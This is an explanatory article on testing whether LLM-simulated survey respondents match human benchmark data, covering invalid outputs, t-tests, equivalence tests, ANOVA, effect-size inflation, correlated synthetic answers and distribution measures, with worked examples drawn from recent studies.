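# Validating LLM-simulated survey respondents against human data: statistical tests, invalid outputs and the effects of excluding them

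## What a synthetic respondent is and what it is checked against

A synthetic respondent is a simulated survey participant. A researcher describes a person to a large language model (age, education, politics and so on), adds a survey question, and records the model's reply as that person's answer. The description is called a persona, and many synthetic respondents together make a synthetic sample, which much of the literature calls a silicon sample. Synthetic samples are cheaper than surveying people, and a survey that takes months to field with people takes minutes with a model. Researchers use these samples to pre-test questionnaires, forecast the results of experiments and estimate what a population thinks. To check whether the answers can be trusted, they compare them with a human benchmark, a set of real people's answers to the same questions.

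The idea took its present form in *Out of One, Many* (2023), by Argyle, Busby and colleagues. They turned each real participant's background answers in the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters, into a short first-person backstory. They then had GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, complete a sentence about how that person had voted. They introduced the term "silicon sample" for the result. In the simulated 2012 vote, the Republican Mitt Romney received 39.1% of the two-party vote, against 40.4% among the survey's participants. For 2020, Donald Trump received 47.2%, against 41.2%.

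Those figures are now out of date. *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (2025), by Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, several of whom worked on the earlier study, compares six newer open models with and without alignment, the human-directed adjustment that follows basic training. The *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), by Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Artificial Societies, tests nine models against twenty sources of human data.

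### From a persona to a row of data

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) publish their prompts and processing rules in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, so one of their questions can serve as an example. It comes from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of US adults, and asks how much confidence the respondent has in the people who run banks: a great deal, only some, or hardly any.

Each persona copies a real GSS respondent's age, sex, race, highest degree, region, political views and party. The prompt lists these as bullet points, instructs the model to predict how that person would answer, shows the three options labeled A, B and C, and requests only the letter. The model's reply is limited to 100 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A small program, the parser, finds the first standalone capital letter in the reply that matches an option and converts it to the survey's code,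 which is 1 for A, 2 for B and 3 for C.

The rule can miscode replies. For example, a reply that began "A person like this would say B" would be recorded as a 1. If the parser finds no valid letter, it flags the reply as an invalid output, and Chen and colleagues exclude that reply from their main accuracy and distribution figures.

About 100 synthetic respondents per question go through this process, and their codes form a column of data laid out like the survey's own. The human column draws on 14,704 GSS respondents from the waves between 2016 and 2024.

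Other studies vary the procedure. Chen and colleagues also tried a prompt that asks for a probability for every option. With open models, Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, use the probability that the model assigns to each option's digit instead of generated text.

### How a model draws an answer

A language model computes a probability for every token that could come next in a text. Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. A single-letter answer takes only one draw. Suppose that after the bank question the model assigns a probability of 0.20 to A, 0.70 to B and 0.10 to C. One run will probably return B, but a hundred runs of the same prompt will return roughly 20 A's, 70 B's and 10 C's. Each persona therefore has a distribution of answers rather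 than one stored answer.

Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens this distribution before the draw. If p_i is the probability of option i at temperature 1, its probability at temperature T is

p_i(T) = p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

At T = 0.5, the probabilities of the three options above become 7%, 91% and 2%. At T = 0.2, B's probability rises to 99.8%. At T = 2, the split is 28%, 52% and 20%. D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026) warn in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* that the same setting may not mean the same thing for two providers, because each implements temperature on its own scale.

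Models also differ in how lopsided their probabilities are to begin with. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, asked each persona a question about vaccine safety ten times at temperature 0.2 and kept the most frequent answer. Agreement across the ten runs, where 1 is perfect, was 0.97 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash but only 0.60 for GPT-5.4-mini. Chen and colleagues ran at temperature 1.0 and still found that only 1.1% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers, and 2.6% of Claude Haiku 4.5's, changed between two runs. Reversing the order of the options had a larger effect than the random draw, changing about 10% of answers for both models.

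The spread of answers in a synthetic sample therefore has two parts. Personas differ from one another in their average answer, and each persona's own answers vary from run to run. Bang and colleagues define reliability as the share that comes from real differences between personas:

reliability = between-persona variance / (between-persona variance + within-persona variance)

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Raising the temperature mostly increases the within-persona part, which is the variation among one persona's repeated answers. A researcher can match the human variance this way but end up with respondents who would contradict themselves if asked again. On the open model Qwen, Bang and colleagues found that the usual methods for getting more varied answers (higher temperature, instructions to be diverse, invented life stories) produced respondents who switched sides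 on an issue about twice as often as real people did. On another open model, Gemma, almost every kind of persona switched sides less often than people did.

### Means, spread and chance

The mean is the sum of the answer codes divided by the number of answers. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and is roughly the typical distance of an answer from the mean. A sample in which half the people answer 2 and half answer 4 has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, while a sample in which everyone answers 3 has the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.

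Sampling error is the chance variation that arises because a survey reaches only some people. Of the 340 GSS respondents Huang and Lee used, 70% agreed or strongly agreed that vaccines are safe. For a simple random sample of n people, the usual error in a share p is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 340), or about 2.5 percentage points.

A null hypothesis is the assumption being tested, usually that two groups do not differ. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. Suppose 76% of a separate synthetic sample of 340 agreed. Two random samples of that size from the same population would differ by six points or more about 8 times in 100, so p is about 0.08. This is above the customary threshold of 0.05, so the researcher would not call the difference statistically significant.

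Two samples of real people also differ, and the expected distance between them is called the noise floor. Bang and colleagues estimate it by comparing two parts of the same human survey. Even a perfect simulator would differ from the human data by about that much.

### Three things a synthetic sample can get right

D'Ecclesiis and colleagues used a 2024 Eurobarometer survey of opinion across the European Union on artificial intelligence at work. They turned each real respondent's record into a profile and sent it to a model with the questionnaire, so every person in the survey had a synthetic counterpart. Because this fixes the mix of people in advance, the exercise tests the model's answers, not its ability to invent a representative population. Their framework separates three properties.

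Predictive validity is agreement person by person. If Y_i is person i's answer and Ỹ_i is the synthetic answer for that person, the researcher averages a measure of error, such as the squared difference, over all the pairs. Distributional validity is agreement between the two overall distributions in their average, spread and shape, regardless of who gave which answer. Substantive validity is agreement between the results of a later analysis run on each set of answers. If A is that analysis (such as a comparison of age groups or a regression) and X is the respondents' characteristics, A(Ỹ, X) should be close to A(Y, X).

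These properties can conflict. Suppose 100 people share one persona, and 70 agree with a statement while 30 disagree. A model that always answers "agree" matches 70 of them, the best possible score, but makes the group look unanimous. A model that answers "agree" at random 70% of the time reproduces the distribution but matches only 58 people on average (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58). A better model would face the same trade-off unless the persona contained something that separates the 70 from the 30. A sample can also match the human distribution without having substantive validity, because shuffling its answers among its personas leaves the distribution unchanged but destroys every link between answers and age, party or education.

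In actual studies, simulated answers have also matched human data on one measure and missed on another. On Huang and Lee's five-point vaccine question, Gemini 3 Flash's mean was only 0.05 points from the human mean, yet 63% of its answers fell into a single category and 1% into the neutral one, which 26% of people chose. In Chen and colleagues' data, asking models for probabilities brought the pooled GSS answers close to the human distribution, but no model predicted individuals better than a lookup table that returns the most common answer among people with similar demographics. The table was right 58.9% of the time. On the bank question, political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in people's answers but up to about 67% in a model's.

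Which failure matters depends on what the researcher wants to do. Filling in answers that particular respondents left blank requires predictive validity. Estimating how a population divides on an issue requires distributional validity, and assigning opinions to the wrong personas does no harm if the overall proportions are right. A study of whether education predicts trust in AI requires simulated data that preserve the relationship between the two. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues chose not to combine the three properties into one score, because the weights would be arbitrary and a strong result on one property could hide a weak result on the one the study needs. Their results support keeping the scores separate, since the model with the smallest individual errors did not match the distribution most closely.

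### Resemblance and guarantees

If a synthetic sample passes the relevant check, what may the researcher conclude about a question that has no human answers? *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews the use of synthetic respondents and distinguishes two strategies.

In the common approach, called heuristic validation, a researcher shows that human and model answers resemble each other in one setting and then treats them as interchangeable in a related one. This evidence is suggestive but can mislead. In one replication of 156 psychology and management experiments, models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. Depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant among people.

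High accuracy does not guarantee unbiased estimates either, because errors can be correlated with the variable under study. If a model overstates Democrats' donations by $5 and understates Republicans' by $5, and the groups are equally large, its average error is zero, but it misestimates the difference between the parties by $10. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which labels that were 90% accurate biased a regression estimate by roughly 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

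The other strategy is statistical calibration. The researcher asks some real people and the model the same questions, measures the model's average error on those people, and subtracts it from the estimate for a larger synthetic sample. Suppose the larger sample's mean is 3.9. If the model averages 3.8 for 300 real people whose own answers average 3.5, its error is 0.3 and the corrected estimate is 3.6. As the samples grow, the estimate converges on the human value and its confidence intervals become trustworthy, even if the model is inaccurate. In the basic version, this guarantee assumes that the real people and the personas come from the same population and that the model has not trained on the answers in question.

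So far the gain has been modest. Adding 100,000 model answers to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas gave estimates at most as precise as 11,275 human decisions would have given. Hullman and colleagues acknowledge that a researcher with enough human data to estimate the correction may not need the model. They see less risk in using simulations to decide which studies to run with people, though models tend to exaggerate effects, which can mislead researchers there too.

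### Limits of the human benchmark

In the ten-day retest that Bang and colleagues used, people's answers moved to the opposite side of the scale's midpoint in 8.1% of cases, partly through error and partly because some people had changed their minds. A simulation can't be expected to match people's individual answers more closely than people match their own. Chidichimo and colleagues point out that a simulation whose answers never vary is also unrealistic. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) asked 30 synthetic respondents the same questions twenty times, and 23 of the 31 models were at least as repeatable as the published human figure. This shows that those models are consistent, but not that their answers are correct.

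Some researchers score simulations relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, interviewed over 1,000 Americans for two hours each, simulated them, and had the real participants repeat the surveys two weeks later. On the GSS, the simulations were 85% as accurate as the participants were at reproducing their own answers. If people repeat 80% of their answers, for example, a score of 85% means that the simulation matched 68%.

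Average answers are more stable than individual people's answers. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), 44 questions appeared in both the 2025 and 2026 waves of a survey, and their mean answers ranked in almost the same order each year (a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 is identical order). The means of individual questions still changed. For example, worry about paying for food fell from 0.35 to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. A good simulation can therefore look inaccurate when it is checked against an old survey.

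Human surveys also lose data because some people never take part and others skip questions. Survey weights can adjust for non-participation only on characteristics that the survey organisation knows. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues started with 16,835 Eurobarometer respondents. After requiring complete answers and complete profiles, they had 12,583 left for two of their three outcomes and 10,935 for the other, a loss of 35%. The benchmark then reflects only the opinions of people who answer everything. Models sometimes lose fewer responses than people do. Argyle and colleagues compared lists of words that people and GPT-3 used to describe each party's supporters. Full compliance would have given 4,214 texts from each source, but they could use only 3,592 from people and 4,083 from GPT-3.

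## Comparing averages with t-tests and analysis of variance

The simplest check after removing invalid outputs is whether the human and model averages agree, and comparisons of means recur among the validation methods that Hullman and colleagues list in their review. The standard tools are the t-test, which compares two groups, and analysis of variance (ANOVA), which compares two or more. Both assume that every answer is an independent draw from some population, which is not true of synthetic respondents.

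### Welch's t-test

The t statistic is the difference between two sample means divided by the size of difference that chance alone would typically produce. Welch's version, which allows the two groups to differ in spread, is

t = (m_S − m_H) / √(s_S²/n_S + s_H²/n_H)

Here m_S and m_H are the mean synthetic and human answers, s_S and s_H are their standard deviations, and n_S and n_H are the numbers of respondents. The denominator is the standard error of the difference. Only answers that remain after exclusions count towards n, m and s, so dropping invalid answers can by itself change whether the difference is statistically significant.

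The null hypothesis is that the two populations have the same mean. It can be true even if the populations differ in spread, in shape or in which people hold which opinion. In large samples, a t-statistic above 1.96 or below −1.96 corresponds to a p-value under 0.05.

Suppose 400 people answer a question on a five-point scale, and their answers have a mean of 3.50 and a standard deviation of 1.1. A model's answers have a mean of 3.65 and a standard deviation of 0.6, so its mean is 0.15 points too high and its answers are a little over half as spread out as people's. These differences stay the same however many synthetic respondents the researcher generates, but the test result changes with that number.

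| Synthetic respondents | Standard error | t | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.101 | 1.5 | 0.14 |
| 5,000 | 0.056 | 2.7 | 0.007 |

With the same model, the difference from the human data is not significant with 50 synthetic respondents but is significant with 5,000. It becomes significant at about 130. Since additional synthetic respondents cost almost nothing, the researcher can determine the test result by choosing n_S, perhaps without noticing. However, t can never exceed 2.73 in this example, because the human part of the standard error (1.1²/400) doesn't shrink when the model produces more answers.

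With 50 respondents, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in means runs from −0.05 to 0.35. The data are therefore compatible with no difference or with a difference of a third of a point, so they don't show that the means are equal. A test on a small sample is more likely to miss a real difference.

Neither run detects the difference in spread. If the model's mean had been exactly 3.50, t would have been zero, even with a standard deviation of 0.6 against 1.1. Real data can also have similar means but very different distributions. *Synthetic Survey Data?* (Chapman, 2026) reproduces a 2025 comparison of people's and a model's ratings of the US president. Among people, 45% strongly disapproved and 21% strongly approved. The model's figures were 7% and 3%, and it put 60% in the milder "disapprove" category. If we code the answers from 1 to 5, the human mean is 2.62 and the model's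 is 2.52. With 1,500 respondents on each side, as in Chapman's calculation, t is only 2.1. A chi-squared test, which compares the counts in every category, gives a statistic of about 1,180, where anything above 9.5 is significant.

Student's t-test, an older version, pools the two variances into one. It is a poor choice here because the synthetic sample is often both larger and less spread out than the human one, so the pooled variance understates the uncertainty in the human mean. With 5,000 synthetic respondents, Student's t is 4.4 and Welch's is 2.7.

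### Testing for equivalence

A researcher who wants to claim that a model matches people needs a test whose null hypothesis is that it doesn't. The usual choice is the two one-sided tests procedure, or TOST. The researcher first fixes a margin ε, the smallest difference that would matter in practice. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least ε in one direction or the other. The two tests use

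t_lower = (m_S − m_H + ε) / SE

t_upper = (m_S − m_H − ε) / SE

where SE is the standard error from Welch's formula. At the 5% level in large samples, t_lower must be above 1.65 and t_upper must be below −1.65. If both conditions hold, the researcher concludes that the difference is smaller than ε. Because equivalence requires both results, the chance of a false claim stays at or below 5% without any correction for running two tests. The procedure gives the same answer as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −ε and ε.

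With a margin of 0.2, the example fails the equivalence test with either 50 or 5,000 synthetic respondents. With 50, t_upper is −0.05/0.101, or −0.5, and the 90% interval runs from −0.02 to 0.32. With 5,000, t_upper is −0.9 and the interval runs from 0.06 to 0.24. Both intervals extend past 0.2. Adding more synthetic respondents would not help. If the observed gap stayed at 0.15, the researcher would need about 1,400 human respondents, instead of 400, to show that the true gap is below 0.2.

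A small sample makes it harder to claim a match under TOST but easier under the t-test. The main weakness of TOST is that the result depends on the chosen margin. With ε = 0.4, the same data pass with only 50 synthetic respondents, so a pass is not evidence of a match if the researcher picked the margin after seeing the results. The noise floor is a sensible scale for setting the margin.

*Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026), a study of exam questions written by language models, uses TOST, an equivalence test it credits to Schuirmann (1987). It also cites Lakens (2017) and Lakens and colleagues (2018), which recommend equivalence tests as a complement to ordinary significance tests. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which concerns models that label data in place of human annotators, includes an equivalence version of its test and finds that it needs substantially more items than a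 non-inferiority version, which tests only whether the model is no worse than people. The non-inferiority version may be enough for labelling, where it is fine for the model to outperform people. A survey simulation needs the equivalence version, which tests for differences in both directions, because a model that answers school maths questions more accurately than the pupils is a worse simulation of them.

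### One-way ANOVA

Studies often compare several models with one human sample. Six models and one group of people make 21 possible pairs, and if all seven means were equal, 21 separate t-tests at the 5% level would produce about one false positive on average. One-way ANOVA starts with a single test:

F = [Σ_j n_j (m_j − m)² / (k − 1)] / [Σ_j Σ_i (y_ij − m_j)² / (N − k)]

There are k groups and N answers in total. Group j has n_j answers with mean m_j, y_ij is the i-th answer in group j, and m is the mean of all answers. The numerator of F measures how far apart the group means are, and the denominator measures the spread of answers within groups. Under the null hypothesis, all k population means are equal and F is close to 1.

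A large F implies that at least one mean differs from the others, but it doesn't identify which. The difference may be between two models rather than between a model and the human respondents. Researchers therefore follow it with a post-hoc test such as Tukey's honestly significant difference (HSD), which compares every pair of groups and keeps the chance of any false positive across all the comparisons at 5%.

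With two groups, F is the square of Student's t, so the standard ANOVA also assumes equal spread. In the example with 5,000 synthetic respondents, F is about 19.7, while the square of Welch's t is 7.3. Welch's version of ANOVA suits these comparisons better.

### Two-way ANOVA and the interaction term

Many simulations are of experiments, not opinion polls. Half the respondents read one version of a message, half read another, and the researcher wants to know whether the model reproduces the effect. A two-way ANOVA crosses the source of the answers (human or model) with the experimental condition (treatment or control), which makes four cells. It tests three null hypotheses. For the main effect of source, the null is that people and the model have the same average answer across conditions. For the main effect of condition, it is that the treatment has no effect when people and the model are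 taken together. For the interaction, it is that the treatment has the same effect on both. The interaction is estimated by

I = (m_S,treatment − m_S,control) − (m_H,treatment − m_H,control)

Suppose the treatment raises people's mean from 3.5 to 3.8 and the model's from 3.9 to 4.2. The model's mean is 0.4 points too high in both conditions, so with enough data the main effect of source will be significant. But the treatment effect is 0.3 points for both people and the model, so the interaction I is zero, and the model's answers are adequate for a researcher who only wants to forecast the treatment effect.

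The interaction is hard to estimate because its standard error combines the uncertainty of four cells. With 100 respondents per cell and the same standard deviations as before, if the human average shifts by 0.3 and the model's doesn't shift at all, I is −0.3, its standard error is 0.18, t is −1.7 and p is about 0.09. A paper could still report that the interaction was not significant, even though the model missed the effect completely.

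The remedy is again an equivalence test, this time on the difference between the two effects. Yang (2026), in *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data*, proposes this test with a standard error that adds up the variances of the four cells. Yang suggests margins of 0.01 for answers on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.05 for effects measured in standard deviations. These margins are demanding. Even if the two observed effects were identical and synthetic answers were unlimited, a margin of 0.05 standard deviations would require roughly 2,200 people in each condition, which is already a large experiment.

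Yang also argues that a well-calibrated model can replace human data, but only in analyses that depend on averages, and assuming that the training data represent the target population. Passing the test would therefore not show that the model reproduces the spread of human answers. Yang's formula for the number of synthetic respondents multiplies the human sample size by λ, the ratio of synthetic to human variance. In the worked example λ is 0.3, so (leaving bias aside) the formula gives 30 synthetic respondents where a human study needs 100. Researchers following the procedure stop if λ exceeds 10, but there is no lower limit, so the procedure counts variance compression as a gain in efficiency.

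### How low variance inflates effects

Researchers often report an effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation. This allows comparisons between studies that used different scales, but the same difference in means produces a larger d in a group with less spread.

Suppose a treatment raises the average answer by 0.3 points both among people and in the model. If the standard deviation is 1.1 in the human data and 0.6 in the synthetic data, d is 0.27 for people, conventionally a small effect, and 0.50 for the model, a medium one. For two equal groups of n respondents, F = n × d²/2. With 100 per group, F is about 3.7 in the human data (p = 0.055) and 12.5 in the synthetic data (p = 0.0005). The raw effects are the same, but only the simulated one is significant at the 5% level. This may account for some of the cases in which models produced significant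 results for effects that were not significant among people, though larger raw effects would do the same.

The inflation also affects planning. An experiment needs about 63 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the simulated effect of d = 0.50, but about 210 per group for the human effect of d = 0.27. A researcher who recruits 63 per group based on the simulation has only a one-in-three chance of detecting the human effect. Reporting the raw differences avoids the problem, as does dividing both differences by the human standard deviation.

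### Studies that compared averages and percentages

Ivetta, Moradbakhti and Calvo (2025), in *Synthetic social data*, compared three open-weight and three closed models with the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. They used 15 questions on economic views and wellbeing and simulated respondents in Argentina, China, the United Kingdom and the United States from their age, sex, education, social class and country. The prompts were in Spanish for Argentina and Mandarin for China. They ran one ANOVA per question and used Tukey's test to compare each model's mean with the human mean. The means differed significantly in 94.4% of the 90 comparisons.

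That percentage is weaker evidence than it looks, because the survey aimed for at least 1,000 people per country, and with samples of that size even small differences become statistically significant. One of the 15 questions also has no meaningful average. It asks whether people live better than their parents did, and codes "better off" as 1, "worse off" as 2 and "about the same" as 3.

Ivetta and colleagues' second analysis is more useful because it measures the size of the error. They drew random human samples of different sizes and counted how often the sample's mean was closer to the full survey's mean than the synthetic mean was. A single person was closer in 47.5% of cases, two people in 60.8%, 16 people in over 86% and 128 people in 97.6%.

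The model in the worked example is off by 0.15 points, and a sample of about 25 people would be closer to the correct answer half the time. The models in this study must usually have been much further off. The human samples had an advantage because they came from the same survey that supplied the correct answer, and so shared any bias in it. But even unrepresentative groups, such as the three upper-class respondents with only primary education, were usually closer than the models.

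*Stochastic Parrots or Singing in Harmony?* (Miklian, Hoelscher and Katsos, 2026) compares model answers with a survey of 420 Silicon Valley developers, which had 25 closed questions on ethics, politics and work. The researchers chose this survey partly because many of its questions were new, so models were unlikely to have seen the answers. They asked five models (versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and a model called Incredible) for 420 completed surveys each, then compared percentages side by side without a t-test, ANOVA or any other formal test.

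Among the real developers, 74% said they would build a feature that restricts people's freedom if their company pressed them to, compared with about 30% of the synthetic developers. The models' answers were closer to one another than to the people's, and they did not reproduce the finding that political centrists worried least about technology's effects. The paper contradicts itself on the influence of chief executives' views. It reports in one place that no more than half of any model's respondents agreed that those views shape products, and in another that at least 75% of every model's respondents agreed.

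A significance test would have added nothing to a gap of 44 points, which is about 14 standard errors. The paper did need statistics to support its claims of agreement. Miklian and colleagues describe the models' demographic and political mix as aligned with the survey, but they set no equivalence margin, the largest difference that would still count as aligned. They also dropped DeepSeek from further analysis, partly because its answers to the harder questions repeated each other word for word, and so removed the model with the least varied answers from the comparison.

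Averages don't suit categorical answers, such as where someone clicks first on a web page, app screen or chart. *What Would GPT Click* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) used chi-squared tests on click counts to compare OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with 3,431 participants from 12 real studies. For other comparisons, it used the Mann-Whitney test, which compares ranks instead of means, because the data did not follow a normal distribution. GPT-4.1 differed significantly from people on 53% of the tasks, and its clicks were less varied. The lack of a significant difference on the other 47% does not show that the model matched people there. On 29% of all the tasks, the model's most popular click differed from people's.

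### Why synthetic respondents are not independent

The standard error shrinks as the sample grows because each additional person adds new information. Synthetic respondents share a model, a prompt template and the wording of a question. If that wording raises many of their answers together, adding more personas repeats the error.

Survey statisticians have a formula for this, developed for samples that include people from the same household or village. If every pair of answers has correlation r, then n answers carry as much information about the mean as

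n / (1 + (n − 1) r)

independent ones. With r = 0.1, 50 respondents are worth about 8, and 5,000 are worth about 10. In the worked example, that would cut the t for 5,000 synthetic respondents from 2.7 to 0.8. The 5,000 answers establish the model's mean for one wording of one prompt very precisely, but they reveal little about what the mean would be under another wording.

Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, measured how much rewording prompts can distort message testing, where a company asks simulated customers which of two messages they prefer. They asked each of 100 shopper personas whether it would be interested in a product, given a line such as "I'd like to buy a pair of sneakers". They worded each message in many equivalent ways, such as using "trainers" for "sneakers", and ran the test on ten open models.

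To count false positives, they split 50 wordings of the sneaker message into two halves and treated the halves as rival messages. Since both halves were about the same product, any significant preference was a false positive. They analysed the results with the sign test, which counts how many personas lean towards each message and compares the count with what coin flips would produce, and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also takes into account how strongly each persona leans. Both tests are standard for paired data and treat the personas as independent. At the 5% level, with 50 personas, the sign test found a preference in 50% to 70% of trials for most of the models. In the worst settings, the false positive rate was over 80%. Adding personas made false positives more common.

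They propose a permutation test that treats the wording, rather than the persona, as the unit of analysis. For each wording j, d_j is the average across personas of the difference in "yes" rates between message A and message B. The test statistic T is the average of the d_j. If the messages don't differ, the labels A and B are interchangeable, so each d_j could equally well have had the opposite sign. The researcher flips the signs at random many times and recomputes T each time. The p-value is the share of these values at least as far from zero as the original T. On the sneaker data, this test produced false positives in 2% to 8% of trials with 50 personas, close to the intended 5%.

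The test can in principle reach significance at the 5% level only with six or more wordings. Five wordings allow only 32 patterns of signs, so the smallest exact p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. With six, it is 2/64, or about 0.03. Helm and Priebe report some significant results with few wordings, probably because they sample the sign patterns at random, so an estimated p-value can fall below 0.05. Going from 5 wordings to 20 raised the test's power (its chance of detecting a real difference) for most models. Going from 10 personas to 50 had a smaller and less consistent effect. Helm and Priebe advise spending a fixed budget on more wordings before more personas or repeated answers.

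Using more wordings cannot remove the effect of which model is chosen. When asked about sneakers and boots, Mistral's 8-billion-parameter model gave answers that favored sneakers, while answers from Qwen's model of the same size favored boots.

In some designs, the simulated responses are even less independent. The models in the developer survey generated 30 to 50 respondents in a single reply, so the respondents' answers are parts of one text. In Kuric and colleagues' main condition, the model's reply gave the number of clicks on each element for a whole simulated population. A test on such counts uses the sample size given in the reply, although the model was not sampled that many times.

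### Choosing the synthetic sample size

If extra synthetic respondents create false precision, how many should a researcher use? Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, answer this for the case in which a new question has no human data but similar questions do. Their confidence interval for the human mean is

ȳ_k ± z × s_k × √(C/k)

where ȳ_k and s_k are the mean and standard deviation of k synthetic answers, z is 1.96 for a 95% interval, and C is a factor above 1 that widens it. They used C = 2 in their experiments. Without C, an interval around a biased mean would cover the true value less often than promised at every k. As k grows, the interval closes in on the model's mean. If that mean is wrong, the interval eventually excludes the human value.

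The researcher chooses k as follows:

1. Collect m earlier questions that people have answered, and generate synthetic answers to each.
2. For each k, compute the interval for every question, and let G(k) be the share of questions whose human average falls outside it.
3. Choose the largest k for which G has stayed at or below α/2 all the way up, where α is the acceptable miss rate, such as 5%.
4. Generate k answers to the new question and report the interval.

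The threshold is α/2 because the human averages are estimates. When an interval misses the true mean, the human average is on the opposite side of that mean from the interval about half the time, and in those cases the interval misses the human average too. The observed miss rate is therefore at least about half the true miss rate.

Huang and colleagues prove that the resulting interval covers the true value with a probability of at least about 1 − α − √(2/m), however bad the model is. A bad model yields a small k and a wide interval. The guarantee is loose when there are few earlier questions. With 200, a nominal 95% interval is guaranteed only 85% coverage, although the miss rates in their experiments were close to the target or below it. The guarantee is also an average over questions, so the interval could miss every time on one difficult topic.

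In the worked example, this method allows far fewer than 5,000 synthetic respondents. If the true mean is 0.15 away from the model's, the interval typically includes it only when 1.96 × 0.6 × √(C/k) is at least 0.15, so k/C can be at most 61. With C = 2, that is about 120 synthetic respondents. If the model's standard deviation were 1.1, like the human one, k/C could be as high as about 207. Variance compression therefore counts against a model under this method, unlike in a t-test or Yang's formula.

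They interpret k/C as the number of people a model is worth. On 385 opinion questions from a US survey panel, GPT-4o was worth about 58 people, the most of the eight models they tested. On 412 school maths questions, no model was worth more than about 20. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier.

The figure of 58 is a high estimate. The proof that links k/C to a number of people covers yes-or-no answers, but the opinion answers were on a five-point scale from −1 to 1. The experiments also used a wider interval than the formula above gives, with an extra term that is large when k is small. For GPT-4o, that term alone adds about 0.36 on each side, whereas the ordinary interval for a real sample of 58 people would be ±0.15 if their answers had a standard deviation of 0.6.

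### Does statistical inference apply at all?

Chapman, a psychologist and former user researcher at Google, rejects such tests altogether, arguing that a researcher can do arithmetic on synthetic survey data "but not statistical inference". Chapman gives three reasons. First, significance tests assume random samples, but the training text, the company's human trainers, the prompt and the choice of personas all shape the answers, and none of them is a random draw from a population. Second, the null hypothesis of no difference is false from the start, because people and language models produce answers by entirely different processes. Third, a match on one survey implies nothing about the next, because nobody can define the space of possible surveys or sample from it. Chapman applies this argument to findings of equivalence as well as difference.

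The second part is right about the ordinary t-test. As the worked example shows, when two means are bound to differ, the test will detect the difference if the sample is large enough. The second part applies much less to an equivalence test, which starts from the assumption that the model's mean and the human mean differ by more than the margin and requires evidence that they don't.

The first part also describes a real fault, which the newer methods address by changing what counts as the sample. In the permutation test, the wordings are the unit. Huang and colleagues' method holds the model and prompt fixed, along with their biases, and the relevant randomness is in the questions. Their proof assumes that the new question and the earlier ones are independent draws from the same collection, but not that the model resembles a population of people.

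This also answers the third part, but only where such a collection exists. A school that adds items to a question bank, or a polling firm that asks similar questions every month, can reasonably treat a new question as one more draw. This would not have worked for the developer survey, because its questions were new and its most valuable results were the surprising ones. Without a stable collection of questions, Chapman's objection still holds, and a favourable test result applies only to the survey the researcher tested.

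Chapman also argues, and Hullman and colleagues concede, that a researcher who has collected enough human data may not need the model. For a one-off survey, this objection often has no good answer. The calibration method can answer it when human answers to earlier questions already exist, because the new question then needs no human respondents. However, the resulting interval may be too wide to be useful.

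## Comparing whole distributions and the relationships between answers

As the ratings of the US president showed, two samples can have nearly the same mean and very different distributions. Suppose 400 people and 400 synthetic respondents answer a question on a five-point scale, with these results:

| Option | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10% | 20% | 30% | 25% | 15% |
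| Synthetic respondents | 0% | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0% |

The means are 3.15 and 3.20, and a t-test finds no significant difference (t ≈ 0.75, p ≈ 0.45). But a quarter of the human respondents chose one of the two extreme options, and none of the synthetic respondents did. Other measures detect this difference, and which one to use depends on whether the options have an order.

### Measures for options without an order

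The chi-squared test starts from the assumption that both samples come from one population. The best estimate of that population's shares is the two samples combined. Option 1 has 40 answers in total, so the test expects 20 in each sample, against the 40 and 0 observed. The statistic is

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

where O is an observed count, E is the expected count, and the sum runs over every option in both samples. Here it is 155, against a threshold of 9.5 for significance.

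Like t, the statistic grows with the sample size. With 4,000 answers on each side and the same shares, it would be ten times larger. Dividing it by the total number of answers and taking the square root removes this effect. For two samples, the result is Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1 and is 0.44 here. The test's p-values become unreliable when expected counts fall below about five.

Total variation distance compares the shares directly. If p_i is the human share for option i and q_i is the synthetic share,

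TV = ½ Σ_i |p_i − q_i|

In the example, TV is ½ × (0.10 + 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.05 + 0.15) = 0.35. At least 35% of the synthetic respondents would have to change their answer for the two distributions to match. TV is also the largest error a researcher could make when using the synthetic respondents to estimate the share of people who chose any group of options. Here, the largest error is for options 3 and 4, which 55% of people and 90% of synthetic respondents chose.

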